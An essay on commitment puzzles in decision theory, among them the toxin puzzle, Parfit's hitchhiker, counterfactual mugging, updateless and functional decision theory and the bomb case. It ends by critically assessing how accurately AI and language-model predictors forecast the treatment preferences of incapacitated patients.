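In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a case in which the reward depends on an intention, not an action. A billionaire offers someone $1,000,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine detects at midnight whether she intends to drink it, and if she does, she gets the money the next morning, before it is time to drink. She can keep the money without drinking. The rules forbid her to give herself an extra incentive to drink, such as a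 bet like the one Schelling's buyer makes.

By the afternoon she will either have the million or not, so drinking will only make her ill. Kavka thought that if she knows she will have no reason to drink, she can't sincerely intend to. People can't form an intention just because having it would be useful.

The driver cares whether the hitchhiker will pay, but the billionaire cares only whether the woman intends, at midnight, to drink. If she sincerely intends to at midnight and changes her mind at breakfast, she still gets the million, even though a forecaster could have correctly predicted that she wouldn't drink. If she has no such intention at midnight but a friend talks her into drinking at noon, she gets nothing, even though a forecast that she would drink would have been correct. So to get the money she must actually have made up her mind by midnight, though she doesn't have to promise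 anything or tell anybody.

With a less reliable machine, she might be able to win by lying. Wapner (2024) considers a lie detector that makes mistakes, and reports estimates that current methods correctly identify both true and false statements 70% to 80% of the time. At 75% accuracy, someone who falsely says she intends to drink has a one-in-four chance of winning the million, worth $250,000 on average. Her chance would be three in four if she could form the intention.

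### Should the traveller pay once he is safe?

By the time the traveller reaches town, he has already benefited from being disposed to pay, and refusing now wouldn't put him back in the desert. Philosophers disagree about whether the benefit of having that disposition can make it rational to pay.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. He was mainly interested in people who are willing to cooperate with others like themselves even when they could gain by cheating. Such people get opportunities that others don't, as long as potential partners can recognise them. Gauthier thought it was enough for people to be "translucent" rather than transparent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guesswork. The low threshold in the hitchhiker example supports him on this point, at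 least when the benefit is much larger than the cost.

Parfit accepted that the disposition is worth having but denied that this makes it rational to act on it. In an example he calls Schelling's answer to armed robbery, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and the robber sees that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but it doesn't follow that what the man does under its influence is. Similarly, a self-interested traveller has good reason to become someone who will later pay, even if paying is then irrational. The theory of self-interest can imply that people should stop being disposed to follow it, but Parfit didn't think this refutes the theory.

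Parfit also used threats to argue against Gauthier. Suppose two people share an island, and one has a bomb and always carries out his threats. The other makes himself into someone who always ignores threats, which is useful because there is then no point in threatening him. But one day, through some lapse, the first man threatens to blow up the island anyway. Gauthier's principle seems to imply that it is rational to ignore this threat even though doing so will kill them both, which Parfit found very hard to believe.

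Gauthier later revised his test to say that it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves the person better off than if he had never adopted it. The man on the island should therefore give in, since ignoring the threat would leave him dead, which is worse than if he had never resolved to ignore threats. The traveller should still pay, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than being left in the desert. Gauthier also thought that the woman in the toxin puzzle should drink, since getting a million dollars and a day's illness is better than getting neither. If so, she can intend to drink. The revised test gives more plausible answers about threats, but Parfit could still ask why the traveller should compare paying with a fate he has already escaped.

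*Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) traces this dispute to a more general disagreement. On the *primacy of action* view, it is rational to plan to do something only if doing it would be rational without the plan. On the *primacy of planning* view, which Verbeek holds, there can be reasons for making a plan that no longer apply when the time comes to act. In his example, Ulysses is walking home past a bar called the Sirens and decides in advance not to join his friends there, because he doesn't trust the judgment he will make at the door. He then has a reason to stick to his decision. This doesn't help the traveller much, because his judgment in town may be sound, and he may be right that paying will get him nothing more. Gauthier has to show that the traveller should pay even if he is in no danger of making a mistake.

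Verbeek has another example in which a plan does seem to create a reason. A mother has one treat for two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter if the coin lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. It lands tails, so it would be unfair to give the treat to Peter. John Broome suggested to Verbeek that this is because Peter would have received it if the coin had landed heads. Verbeek replies that this hypothetical fact was true only because the mother had actually made that decision. Fairness may also give the traveller a reason to pay the driver, but Gauthier wanted to show that he should pay even if he cares only about himself.

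Schwarz offers causal decision theorists a way to accept that binding is useful without accepting Gauthier's conclusion. He uses "binding" to mean making one's future self carry out a plan automatically. A woman who bound herself before Newcomb's predictor acted will take one box, but she won't be *deciding* to take it. Similarly, a traveller who had bound himself would hand over $1,000 in town without making any decision there that could be rational or irrational.

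Schwarz also doubts that one-boxers do better in general. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in this new game, but people committed to one-boxing in the original get only $1,000, while two-boxers get $1,001,000. So we can't say which disposition is more profitable without knowing which predictor we are likely to meet.

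A reader replied to Schwarz that people often reward others for being trustworthy, whereas hardly anyone rewards people for being disposed to take both boxes. Such rewards are a good reason to want to be trustworthy, though they depend on how other people behave. Schwarz answered that most people also care about integrity and their reputation, which may give them an ordinary reason to pay. A traveller who cares about neither can appeal to Gauthier's revised test only if he had planned to pay, and he may never have thought about paying before the driver stopped.

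## Acting on commitments you never made

Parfit's hitchhiker could talk to the driver before she decided whether to rescue him. But sometimes a person learns about a deal only after it has gone against her, so she never had the chance to promise anything or make a plan. Some decision theorists think she should still do what she would have committed to beforehand.

### The coin that landed tails

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) gives the standard example. A predictor that everyone knows to be honest tells Ana that the fair coin it just tossed landed tails. It had planned to ask her for $100 on tails. On heads, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would have paid the $100 on tails. She will never meet the predictor again, and nothing else depends on what she does.

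If Ana pays, she loses $100 and gets nothing for it. But if someone had described the game to her before the toss, a policy of paying on tails would have been worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and refusing would have been worth nothing. Nesov points out that she could then have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused to pay. But she first heard of the game after the coin had landed, when it was too late to sign anything.

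The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability *q*, whichever policy she has, her average payoffs are:

- 0.5 × *q* × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000*q* − $50 if she would pay
- 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × $10,000 = $5,000(1 − *q*) if she would refuse

Paying is the better policy if 10,000*q* > 5,050, or *q* > 0.505. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time (*q* = 0.9), people who pay receive $4,450 on average, while people who refuse receive $500.

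The hitchhiker has already been rescued when he reaches the cash machine, but Ana hasn't received anything and never will. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so she can't assume that copies of her in other branches of the universe are collecting $10,000.

One of Nesov's readers offers a more familiar case. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour buys a ticket for you. It loses, and he asks you for $100. Another reader answers that you owe it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 on average when he bought it. Many people would agree, but unlike the predictor, who has spent nothing on Ana, your neighbour spent $100 on your behalf, and you have to go on living next to him.

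### Doing what you would have committed to

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, Ana should pay. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) sum it up in *Embedded Agency* as doing "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". On more familiar theories, Ana chooses the best action given that the coin landed tails. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before she learned the result, then takes the action it prescribes for tails. She still uses the result, since a policy can prescribe different actions for heads and tails.

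Most of the time this makes no difference because, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes, the best policy is usually to take what you have observed into account. For example, the best policy about umbrellas is to carry one when it looks like rain, which people do anyway without thinking about policies. The theories recommend different actions when someone else's behaviour depends on what you would do in a situation that may never arise.

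*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows that to act as you would ideally have precommitted to act, you have to both choose a policy and stop relying on your observations when you compare policies. If Ana takes it as given that the coin landed tails when she compares policies, she will refuse to pay, because paying on tails costs her $100 and refusing costs nothing.

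Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game with the same structure as the mugging. A player draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to her opponent. He then states the probability *p* that it is high, and she loses *p*² dollars, so she wants *p* to be as small as possible. If she draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always does this, an opponent who understands her will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, he has to say 50%, and she loses only 25 cents each time. So an updateless player hides a low card even in a single game, and loses 25 cents for the sake of keeping a high card secret, though she didn't draw one.

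Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, puts forward a similar theory, which he calls *cohesive decision theory*. He defines a comprehensive strategy (CS) as one that specifies what to do in every decision problem a person might face. Its value is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(*wᵢ* : CS) · iu(*wᵢ*)

Here ic(*wᵢ* : CS) is how likely the person initially thought the possible world *wᵢ* was, supposing she follows the strategy, and iu(*wᵢ*) is how much she initially valued that world. She should perform the action selected by the strategy with the highest total. If Ana initially gave heads and tails equal chances and valued only money, strategies on which she pays have a total $4,950 higher than those on which she doesn't, as before.

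Meacham stresses that this theory doesn't require Ana to have made a commitment or a plan. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* distinguishes updateless agents from *resolute* ones, who take new information into account but still carry out their earlier plans. A resolute person would pay if she had planned to. Ana has no plan to carry out, so paying is rational for her only under an updateless theory.

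### Satan's apple

Defenders of more familiar theories can say that Ana's only problem was that she had no chance to bind herself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) make this kind of argument about a different case in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a finite time. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. The whole apple is worth 1 to her and expulsion is worth −10.

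If Eve is sure that taking one piece won't affect which others she takes, she should take the first piece. If she is going to take infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra apple. If she isn't, one more piece won't get her expelled. The same goes for every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

If Eve could irrevocably bind herself to take the first million pieces and no more, she would eat nearly the whole apple and stay in the Garden. An ordinary plan to do this won't help, because after the millionth piece she will have a compelling reason to take another. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people like Eve can be perfectly rational and are ruined only by their inability to bind themselves. To make this easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding for Eve whether to take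 one particular piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should tell her to take piece 37.

This argument relies on what Meacham calls the *Binding Principle*, the idea that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle by comparing it with a similar claim about randomising. In a well-known case, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. Whichever city the man decides on, causal decision theory then ranks the other higher. Defenders of the theory sometimes say that he could avoid this by tossing a coin that Death can't predict. That would give him a 50% chance of surviving, but only because he would be in a much easier situation. It doesn't show that the theory's recommendations are good when he has no such coin.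 Meacham thinks it is equally irrelevant that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself.

He accepts that we shouldn't blame a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid unless the agent binds herself. But cohesive decision theory lets Eve stop after finitely many pieces without binding herself, because it evaluates whole strategies.

This is a good reply if we judge a theory by how things go for the people who follow it. Arntzenius and colleagues judge choices one at a time, and hold that a person whose every choice is rational can't be faulted. They can agree that Eve would be better off with Meacham's theory and still say that it gives her bad advice about piece 1,000,001. Schwarz offers them some support on different grounds. He is sympathetic to the view that ideally rational agents could bind themselves, and has argued that they could also randomise. If so, Eve's trouble comes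 from a limitation that an ideal agent wouldn't have.

Cohesive decision theory also has a drawback, which Meacham himself points out. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere in her local bar, but thinks she will probably start drinking if she goes. Under the theory, she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. This evaluation assumes that she will stick to whichever strategy she chooses. Professor Procrastinate avoids that mistake by turning down the book review.

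### A single general commitment

Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests replacing all these hypothetical commitments with a single actual one, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied calls this the "great commitment". Suppose a blackmailer knows something embarrassing about Ana and could demand $100 to keep it quiet. Making the threat has some downside for him, so he will make it only if he predicts that she will pay. If Ana has made the great commitment, she will refuse even if she had never thought about blackmail before, and a blackmailer who predicts well will leave her alone.

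Schmied doesn't claim that paying or refusing in such cases is rational. Decision theory can keep its usual account of rational choice, and "commitment theory" will study how people should make their future selves act irrationally. Schmied thinks people can do this, much as someone can tell herself in the evening to get up early and then find that she does.

According to Schmied, the great commitment gives the same advice as the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present in *Functional Decision Theory*. That theory tells people to choose as if they were settling the output of their decision procedure wherever it occurs, including in a predictor's model of them. But one of Schmied's readers objects that the commitment would make a person updateless only about things she learns *after* making it. To see why, suppose Ana makes it in April and the predictor asks her for $100 in May:

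| Situation when she commits in April | Could committing to pay get her the $10,000? | Does the updateless rule tell her to pay in May? |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor hasn't tossed the coin or predicted what she will do | Yes, if the coin lands heads | Yes |
| It has done both, but she doesn't know how the coin landed | No, because the prediction is already fixed | Yes |
| She already knows that the coin landed tails | No | Yes |

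An evidential decision theorist might dispute the middle row, since Ana's commitment is evidence that the predictor foresaw it. But if Ana cares only about what her commitment will cause, the only games she has a reason to include are those that begin after April. Meacham makes a similar point about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor acts before the chooser is born. A causal decision theorist will then take both boxes even if she can bind herself.

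Schmied replies that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting us accurately enough. That is probably true, but it means that the great commitment matches the updateless rule in practice only because the cases in the last two rows hardly ever arise. In those cases, Ana has no actual commitment that she had reason to make.

### The bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case that many people regard as a refutation of functional decision theory. In Schmied's version, the last person in the universe has to take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box contains a glitter bomb, which would take her several hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains either nothing or a real bomb that would burn her slowly to death. A long-dead predictor predicted what she would do if she saw a bomb on the left. It put the bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that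 she would go right, and left that box empty if it predicted that she would go left. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She sees a bomb in the left-hand box.

Almost everyone would go right. But consider the two policies before the prediction:

- If she would go right on seeing a bomb, the predictor will almost certainly put one there, and she will spend several hours cleaning.
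- If she would go left on seeing a bomb, there will almost certainly be no bomb, and she can take the empty box. She burns to death only if the predictor makes a mistake, with a probability of 10⁻²⁴.

So going left is the better policy unless burning to death is more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. People accept far greater risks of death when they drive to the shops. Under both the updateless rule and Meacham's theory, she should therefore take the box with the bomb in it, assuming her initial beliefs matched the story.

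Schmied reports that Schwarz calls this recommendation "insane". The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a post also called *Functional Decision Theory*, says that no academic decision theorist accepts the theory. A reader of that post replies that many accomplished philosophers in industry accept some form of it.

The great commitment makes the woman's behaviour easier to understand. Schmied imagines her crying, cursing the predictor and lunging for the right-hand box, but being unable to take it because that would betray her past self. She has gambled on very good odds and lost. We can think she is tragically unlucky, or too loyal to an earlier decision, without calling it *rational* for her to burn. Schmied admits that whether anyone could go through with it is an empirical question.

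The same defence doesn't apply to a woman who never made the great commitment, because she wouldn't be betraying anyone by going right. On Schmied's view, she can take the glitter bomb and clean up the glitter. Under updateless decision theory, she should still go left and burn. Timing also matters for the first woman. If the predictor died before she made her commitment, she is in the middle row of the table, and committing to go left couldn't have kept the bomb out of the box.

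The case is so improbable that someone might doubt it tests anything. One of Schmied's readers finds it strange that the woman has to believe in a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error only if she goes left. If she goes right, the predictor was correct and nothing unusual has happened. In real life, a woman who was sure she would go left and then saw a bomb should suspect that she had misunderstood the set-up or lost her mind. Schmied agrees, but points out that the example stipulates what the woman believes. The mugging is a better test in this respect, since a coin landing tails is not improbable.

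### Which earlier self?

Suppose Ana should do what an earlier self would have committed to. She had never heard of the predictor before the toss, so no earlier self considered the matter. The rule therefore depends on an imaginary earlier self who knows about the game but not how the coin will land. But the coin is deterministic, so an imaginary self who knew enough physics would have known that it would land tails and would have refused to commit.

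The answer depends on the probability *h* that the earlier self gives to heads. The policy of paying is worth $10,000*h* − $100(1 − *h*), which is positive only if *h* is above 100/10,100, or about 0.99%. If Ana was convinced as a child that coins nearly always land tails, and put heads at 0.5%, paying would have looked like a loss of $49.50 on average. It would be odd if that childhood belief gave her a reason to keep her money now.

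Meacham considers three ways to choose the initial beliefs in his formula. They could be the first beliefs the person ever had, but he finds this arbitrary, since we could just as well use her last ones. They could be her *ur-priors*, the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. Or they could be the initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation. He prefers ur-priors to her first beliefs, but philosophers disagree about whether everyone should have the same ur-priors. If they can differ, two people who now agree about everything in the mugging may get different advice from the formula.

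We also have to decide which facts the earlier self should forget. One of Nesov's readers imagines a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* to pay Nesov's predictor. Suppose the earlier self thinks she will meet the rival with probability *r* and Nesov's predictor otherwise. Committing to pay is worth $4,950(1 − *r*) and committing to refuse is worth $10,000*r*, so she should commit to paying only if *r* is below about 0.33. Schwarz has a similar example, in which a demon rewards two-boxers. Another reader answers that Ana is now talking to Nesov's predictor, so she can ignore the rival. But then it is unclear why she may use what she has learned about the predictor and not what she has learned about the coin. A consistent defender of updatelessness should say that the rival counts, and that Ana should pay because she had no reason to expect one.

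*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a mugging that repeats on a single coin toss. If each request for $100 comes with its own $10,000 prize for heads, paying looks worth $4,950 every time, judged from before the toss. After 100 requests Ana will have paid $10,000, although she has known since the first request that the coin landed tails. Someone who was willing to pay once may well wonder whether the view from before the toss deserves so much weight.

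### Possibilities nobody considered

An earlier self may also have failed to think of something important. Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry in *Open-minded updatelessness* that AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of every relevant possibility, because whoever commits first often has an advantage. They illustrate this with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

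Alice's opponent can predict her perfectly, and she assumes he will swerve if he foresees that she won't. She gets 0 if he alone swerves, −1 if she alone does, and −10 if they crash, so she adopts the policy of never swerving. Then she sees him driving straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be someone who never swerves, whatever he predicts.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps driving. An *open-minded* one asks what probability she should have given it at the start, if she had thought of it, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If the probability is *c*, never swerving is worth −10*c* on average and swerving when he drives on is worth −1, so she should swerve if *c* is above 10%. At 50%, for example, never swerving is worth −5 on average.

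However, an ordinary opponent may foresee this. He can drive straight at Alice to make her think of drivers who never swerve, and she will then give way. She gets −1, where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no agent can both always follow the policy that is best according to her improved understanding and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They would rather be exploited occasionally than stay committed to a plan that overlooked something important.

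This seems the better choice, but it means that an open-minded Alice follows a policy she *should* have adopted, judged from a standpoint she never occupied, instead of the one she actually adopted. Schmied's great commitment probably works the same way, since it refers to what it would have been good to commit to, and a person may change her mind about that as she learns more.

### Why a merely possible commitment should count

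The predictor can't complain if Ana keeps her $100, because she promised it nothing. As Dworkin said of hypothetical contracts, a commitment she would have made isn't a commitment. So if she should pay, it must be for her own sake.

The reasons behind a hypothetical agreement can still count even if no one actually agreed, as the unconscious patient's wish to live does. But Ana would have committed to paying in order to get an even chance of $10,000. That chance has gone, so her reason for committing no longer applies.

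Meacham discusses a similar complaint, that people should do what seems reasonable given their current beliefs, not their initial ones. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" already means having the highest expected value by current beliefs. He thinks we are justified in accepting cohesive decision theory to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct. That standard is fair, and the theory meets it in the case of Satan's apple. But Meacham himself lists as counterintuitive the result that, under the evidential form of his theory, a person facing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should leave behind $1,000 that she can see. The advice to pay the mugger is at best disputed, and hardly anyone finds it intuitive to choose the bomb.

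A defender of updatelessness could appeal to consistency instead. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* reports a principle of Brian Weatherson's for problems that involve only one real choice. If it is rational to decide in advance to do something should a certain situation arise, then you rationally should do it when the situation arises. The defender might argue that Ana therefore can't approve of the policy of paying and then refuse to pay. But the article gives a reason to doubt that whether to commit to paying is the same question as whether to pay. The first question is about a whole gamble, including outcomes that will never happen, and the second is about only part of it. If so, Ana can consistently think that she should have committed to paying, given the chance, and that she should now keep her money.

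The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's essay, also separates the question of which *act* is rational from the question of which decision-making *procedure* it is rational to have. He thinks Newcomb's problem shows that the best procedure may not recommend the rational act, though people expect it to. He compares this with the conflict in ethics between doing the most good on each occasion and following the rule that does the most good overall. On this view, the best procedure for someone who may meet Nesov's predictor requires her to pay, and anyone who has really adopted it will hand over the $100. Ana hasn't adopted it, and she can't get the $10,000 by acting as though she had.

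## AI predictions for patients who cannot choose

Ana could still decide whether to hand over her $100, whatever the prediction was, but a patient in a coma can't choose her own treatment, so other people have to choose it for her. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when they face an important choice.

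Doctors should first look for the patient's own instructions. Ideally she wrote an *advance directive*, a document in which a competent person says what treatment she would accept or refuse later, or who should decide for her. If she left no instructions, a surrogate, usually a close relative, should use *substituted judgment*, which means deciding as she would have decided. If nobody knows enough about her values to do this, the surrogate should choose what is in her best interests. The patient's instructions don't settle most cases, because many people never write a directive, and the directives people do write are often vague or describe a different situation.

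### Why substituted judgment invites prediction

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in her present circumstances if she had been able to. The claim is that the right choice is the one she would have made. In some cases, like that of the teacher with dementia, the question has no single answer, but it looks like a question of fact. If a machine can predict this more reliably than a relative can, it seems that doctors should use the machine's prediction.

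Relatives are not very reliable at predicting what a patient would want. Researchers have tested such predictions by asking people what they would want in imaginary medical situations and asking their surrogates to guess the answers. In a review of these studies that Funer and Hempeler cite, the surrogates were wrong about a third of the time. Many surrogates also find making decisions for a patient distressing and feel guilty afterwards.

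In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health and values, and about the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Rid and Wendler described three ways to use the estimate. It could inform the discussion between doctors and family. It could be a "weak default", which doctors follow unless the patient's surrogate decision-maker objects. Or it could be a "strong default", which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think that it conflicts with the patient's values.

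Ten years later, Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version called the P4 in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would further train a large language model on one person's emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to hypothetical choices. Doctors could then use this "digital psychological twin" to predict what the patient would want. The team had not finished a prototype by early 2026.

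### How accurate are the predictions?

Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues built something similar, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want doctors to try to resuscitate her if her heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information hospitals are likely to have on file, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted this more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

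Beating the partners is an achievement, but how impressive 70.6% accuracy is depends on how evenly people are divided over resuscitation. If 65% of people wanted it, a rule that predicted "yes" for everybody would be right 65% of the time. The prototype also isn't a language model trained on one person's words, so its accuracy is weak evidence about whether a P4 would work.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, researchers showed GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, 28 of a patient's choices between cancer treatments and asked it to predict 20 more. It was right about 70% of the time, but the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, note that such results come from data in which people's preferences are very similar.

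Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, are more encouraged by a study of 1,052 Americans, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript and asked it to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and did so again two weeks later. Park and colleagues originally reported that the models predicted the participants' first answers about 85% as accurately as the participants' own second answers did.

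The 85% figure is the models' accuracy divided by people's consistency with their own earlier answers, so the models were right less than 85% of the time. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. A model that matches 68 of her original answers scores 68/80, or 85%, but it gets 32 answers wrong. Dividing by her consistency shows how close the model comes to what anyone could expect of it, but the result isn't comparable with an undivided score. Earp and colleagues say that about 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But if patients also repeated 80% of their choices, surrogates who were right 67% of the time would score 67/80 on the same measure, or about 84%.

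In a later version of the study, Park and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and reported the undivided figures, shown here with the ratios they imply:

| Source of the predicted answers | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| A model given only demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| A model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
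| A model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Someone who always guessed the most common answer would score 75% by the divided measure. The interviews added about ten percentage points to the undivided score, and the interviews and surveys together added more than 13. So the models learned something about the individuals, but much less than a score of 85% or 92% might suggest. The extra information didn't help them predict what people would do in games played for real money. Such games have little to do with medicine, but the result suggests that information about a person can improve a model's predictions of her opinions without improving its predictions of her choices.

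### Predicting one person or people in general

A model can predict most patients' choices correctly without using much information about any of them. Suppose 80 patients in 100 would accept a ventilator. A model that always predicts "accept" is right for those 80 but wrong for all 20 who would refuse, and these 20 most need a personalised prediction.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested whether this is happening in studies of "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. One of their data sets, Twin-2K-500, contains more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its twins have an average accuracy of 71.7%, or about 88% of the consistency people show when they answer the same questions again. Ahn and colleagues found that a much simpler method, predicting the average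 answer to each question for everybody, did better than the twins in this data set and the three others they examined, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100.

They then looked only at how far each person's answers differed from the average. The models' predictions accounted for 2% to 11% of this variation. Some of the rest was unpredictable noise, but when people in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions twice, about 61% of the variation was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but dislike cilantro. The model recovered about a tenth of this pattern, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

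These findings are less favourable than Park and colleagues' results but don't contradict them. Park and colleagues had long interviews and a newer model, and they counted exact matches on the General Social Survey. Ahn and colleagues mostly measured how close a prediction came, and the average answer is rarely very far from any one person's. A good score alone doesn't show that a model has understood a person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, published in November 2026, reports the same problem with personality questionnaires, where many models had low average errors even though their predictions stayed close to what they would have predicted for anyone.

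Asking people directly relevant questions may work better. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers asked language models to predict which of two patients a particular person would give a kidney to. Giving the models 20 of that person's earlier decisions hardly improved their predictions. But a small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right about 82% of the time when people had to choose one of the patients, so the decisions contained useful information that the language models did not make good use of. Newer models may do better. One of Earp's co-authors, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors, is working on a method that asks patients to choose between treatments in concrete scenarios. This works only for patients who answer the questions before they lose capacity.

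### Checking a prediction about someone who can't answer

Suppose a P4 predicts that a man would refuse a ventilator, his daughter agrees, and he dies. He couldn't confirm the prediction while he was incapacitated, and he may have left no record of his views. If the doctors had ventilated him and he had recovered, they could have asked him whether it was right, but Earp and colleagues point out that his answer might differ from the one he would have given before he fell ill. Serious illness can change what people want, and some philosophers think it can even change who they are.

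Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, contrast software that predicts what a patient would choose with software that helps doctors make a diagnosis. If diagnostic software classifies a lump as harmless, later tests may show that it was cancer, and the doctors can learn from the mistake. A hospital that followed 100 predictions of patients' choices, each with a 70% chance of being right, would make about 30 mistakes and might never find out which they were.

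Earp and colleagues think researchers should test predictors on people who can still answer. Researchers could ask competent people about imaginary situations, as they do when they test surrogates. They could also study people who are about to lose capacity, and compare the predictions with what these people say shortly beforehand and, if they recover, afterwards. Giving relatives and machines the same test would be a fair way to compare them. But it wouldn't show that either would be right about a patient in intensive care, who may now decide differently from how she answered an imaginary question last year. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found most patients' wishes about the end of life are stable, but about 30% change unpredictably.

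It is also unclear whether a P4 should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values, a question raised by the critic Schwan. Earp and colleagues say it should predict the one that best fits her values. They don't want a P4 to predict that a patient would refuse an injection just because he is terrified of needles, and they cite Enoch's discussion of such a patient. This is sensible, but it makes the test results harder to interpret. If a man says on a questionnaire that he would refuse the injection, and the P4 correctly identifies that his deeper values favour it, researchers will count its answer as a mistake.

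### Would a correct prediction respect the patient?

Suppose a predictor estimates that 80% of retired Catholic women with a patient's level of education would refuse a feeding tube, and the patient would in fact have refused one. The prediction is right, but it isn't based on anything she thought about feeding tubes. If her daughter had reached the same conclusion by remembering how she talked about a dying friend, many people would feel that this respected her in a way that relying on survey data does not. That difference is the basis of a common objection to Rid and Wendler's proposal. Earp and colleagues designed the P4, which would use the patient's own words, partly to answer this objection.

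Starke and Jox don't think this is enough. In their view, people respect someone's autonomy by understanding her reasons and applying them, whereas a prediction could be accurate by chance. They add that only another autonomous agent can fully respect a person's autonomy, which would rule out any machine, however well it understood her.

Earp and colleagues reply that a P4 only has to provide information. If a family wants to respect their grandfather's autonomy, it helps them to know that he would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if they don't know why. Relatives' poor record at guessing suggests that they often don't know a patient's reasons either. A P4 could also provide reasons. John's family might learn from it that in 1990 he emailed a friend whose father couldn't communicate after a stroke, and said that he would never want to be kept alive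 like that. The family could then decide how much weight to give the email.

The reply about information is convincing as long as people treat the prediction as information. The email example gives less support for the P4, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer. If the family looks up the email and finds it persuasive, they are relying on what John wrote and hardly need the prediction.

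Starke and Jox also doubt that surrogates would feel able to ignore a machine that had proved more accurate than they are, so in practice its predictions would determine the choice. Earp and colleagues want its use to be optional and want families and doctors to remain responsible. But one of their reviewers warned that families might feel obliged to use even an optional P4. Earp and colleagues accept this risk and suggest starting with small trials that measure how much pressure people feel to defer.

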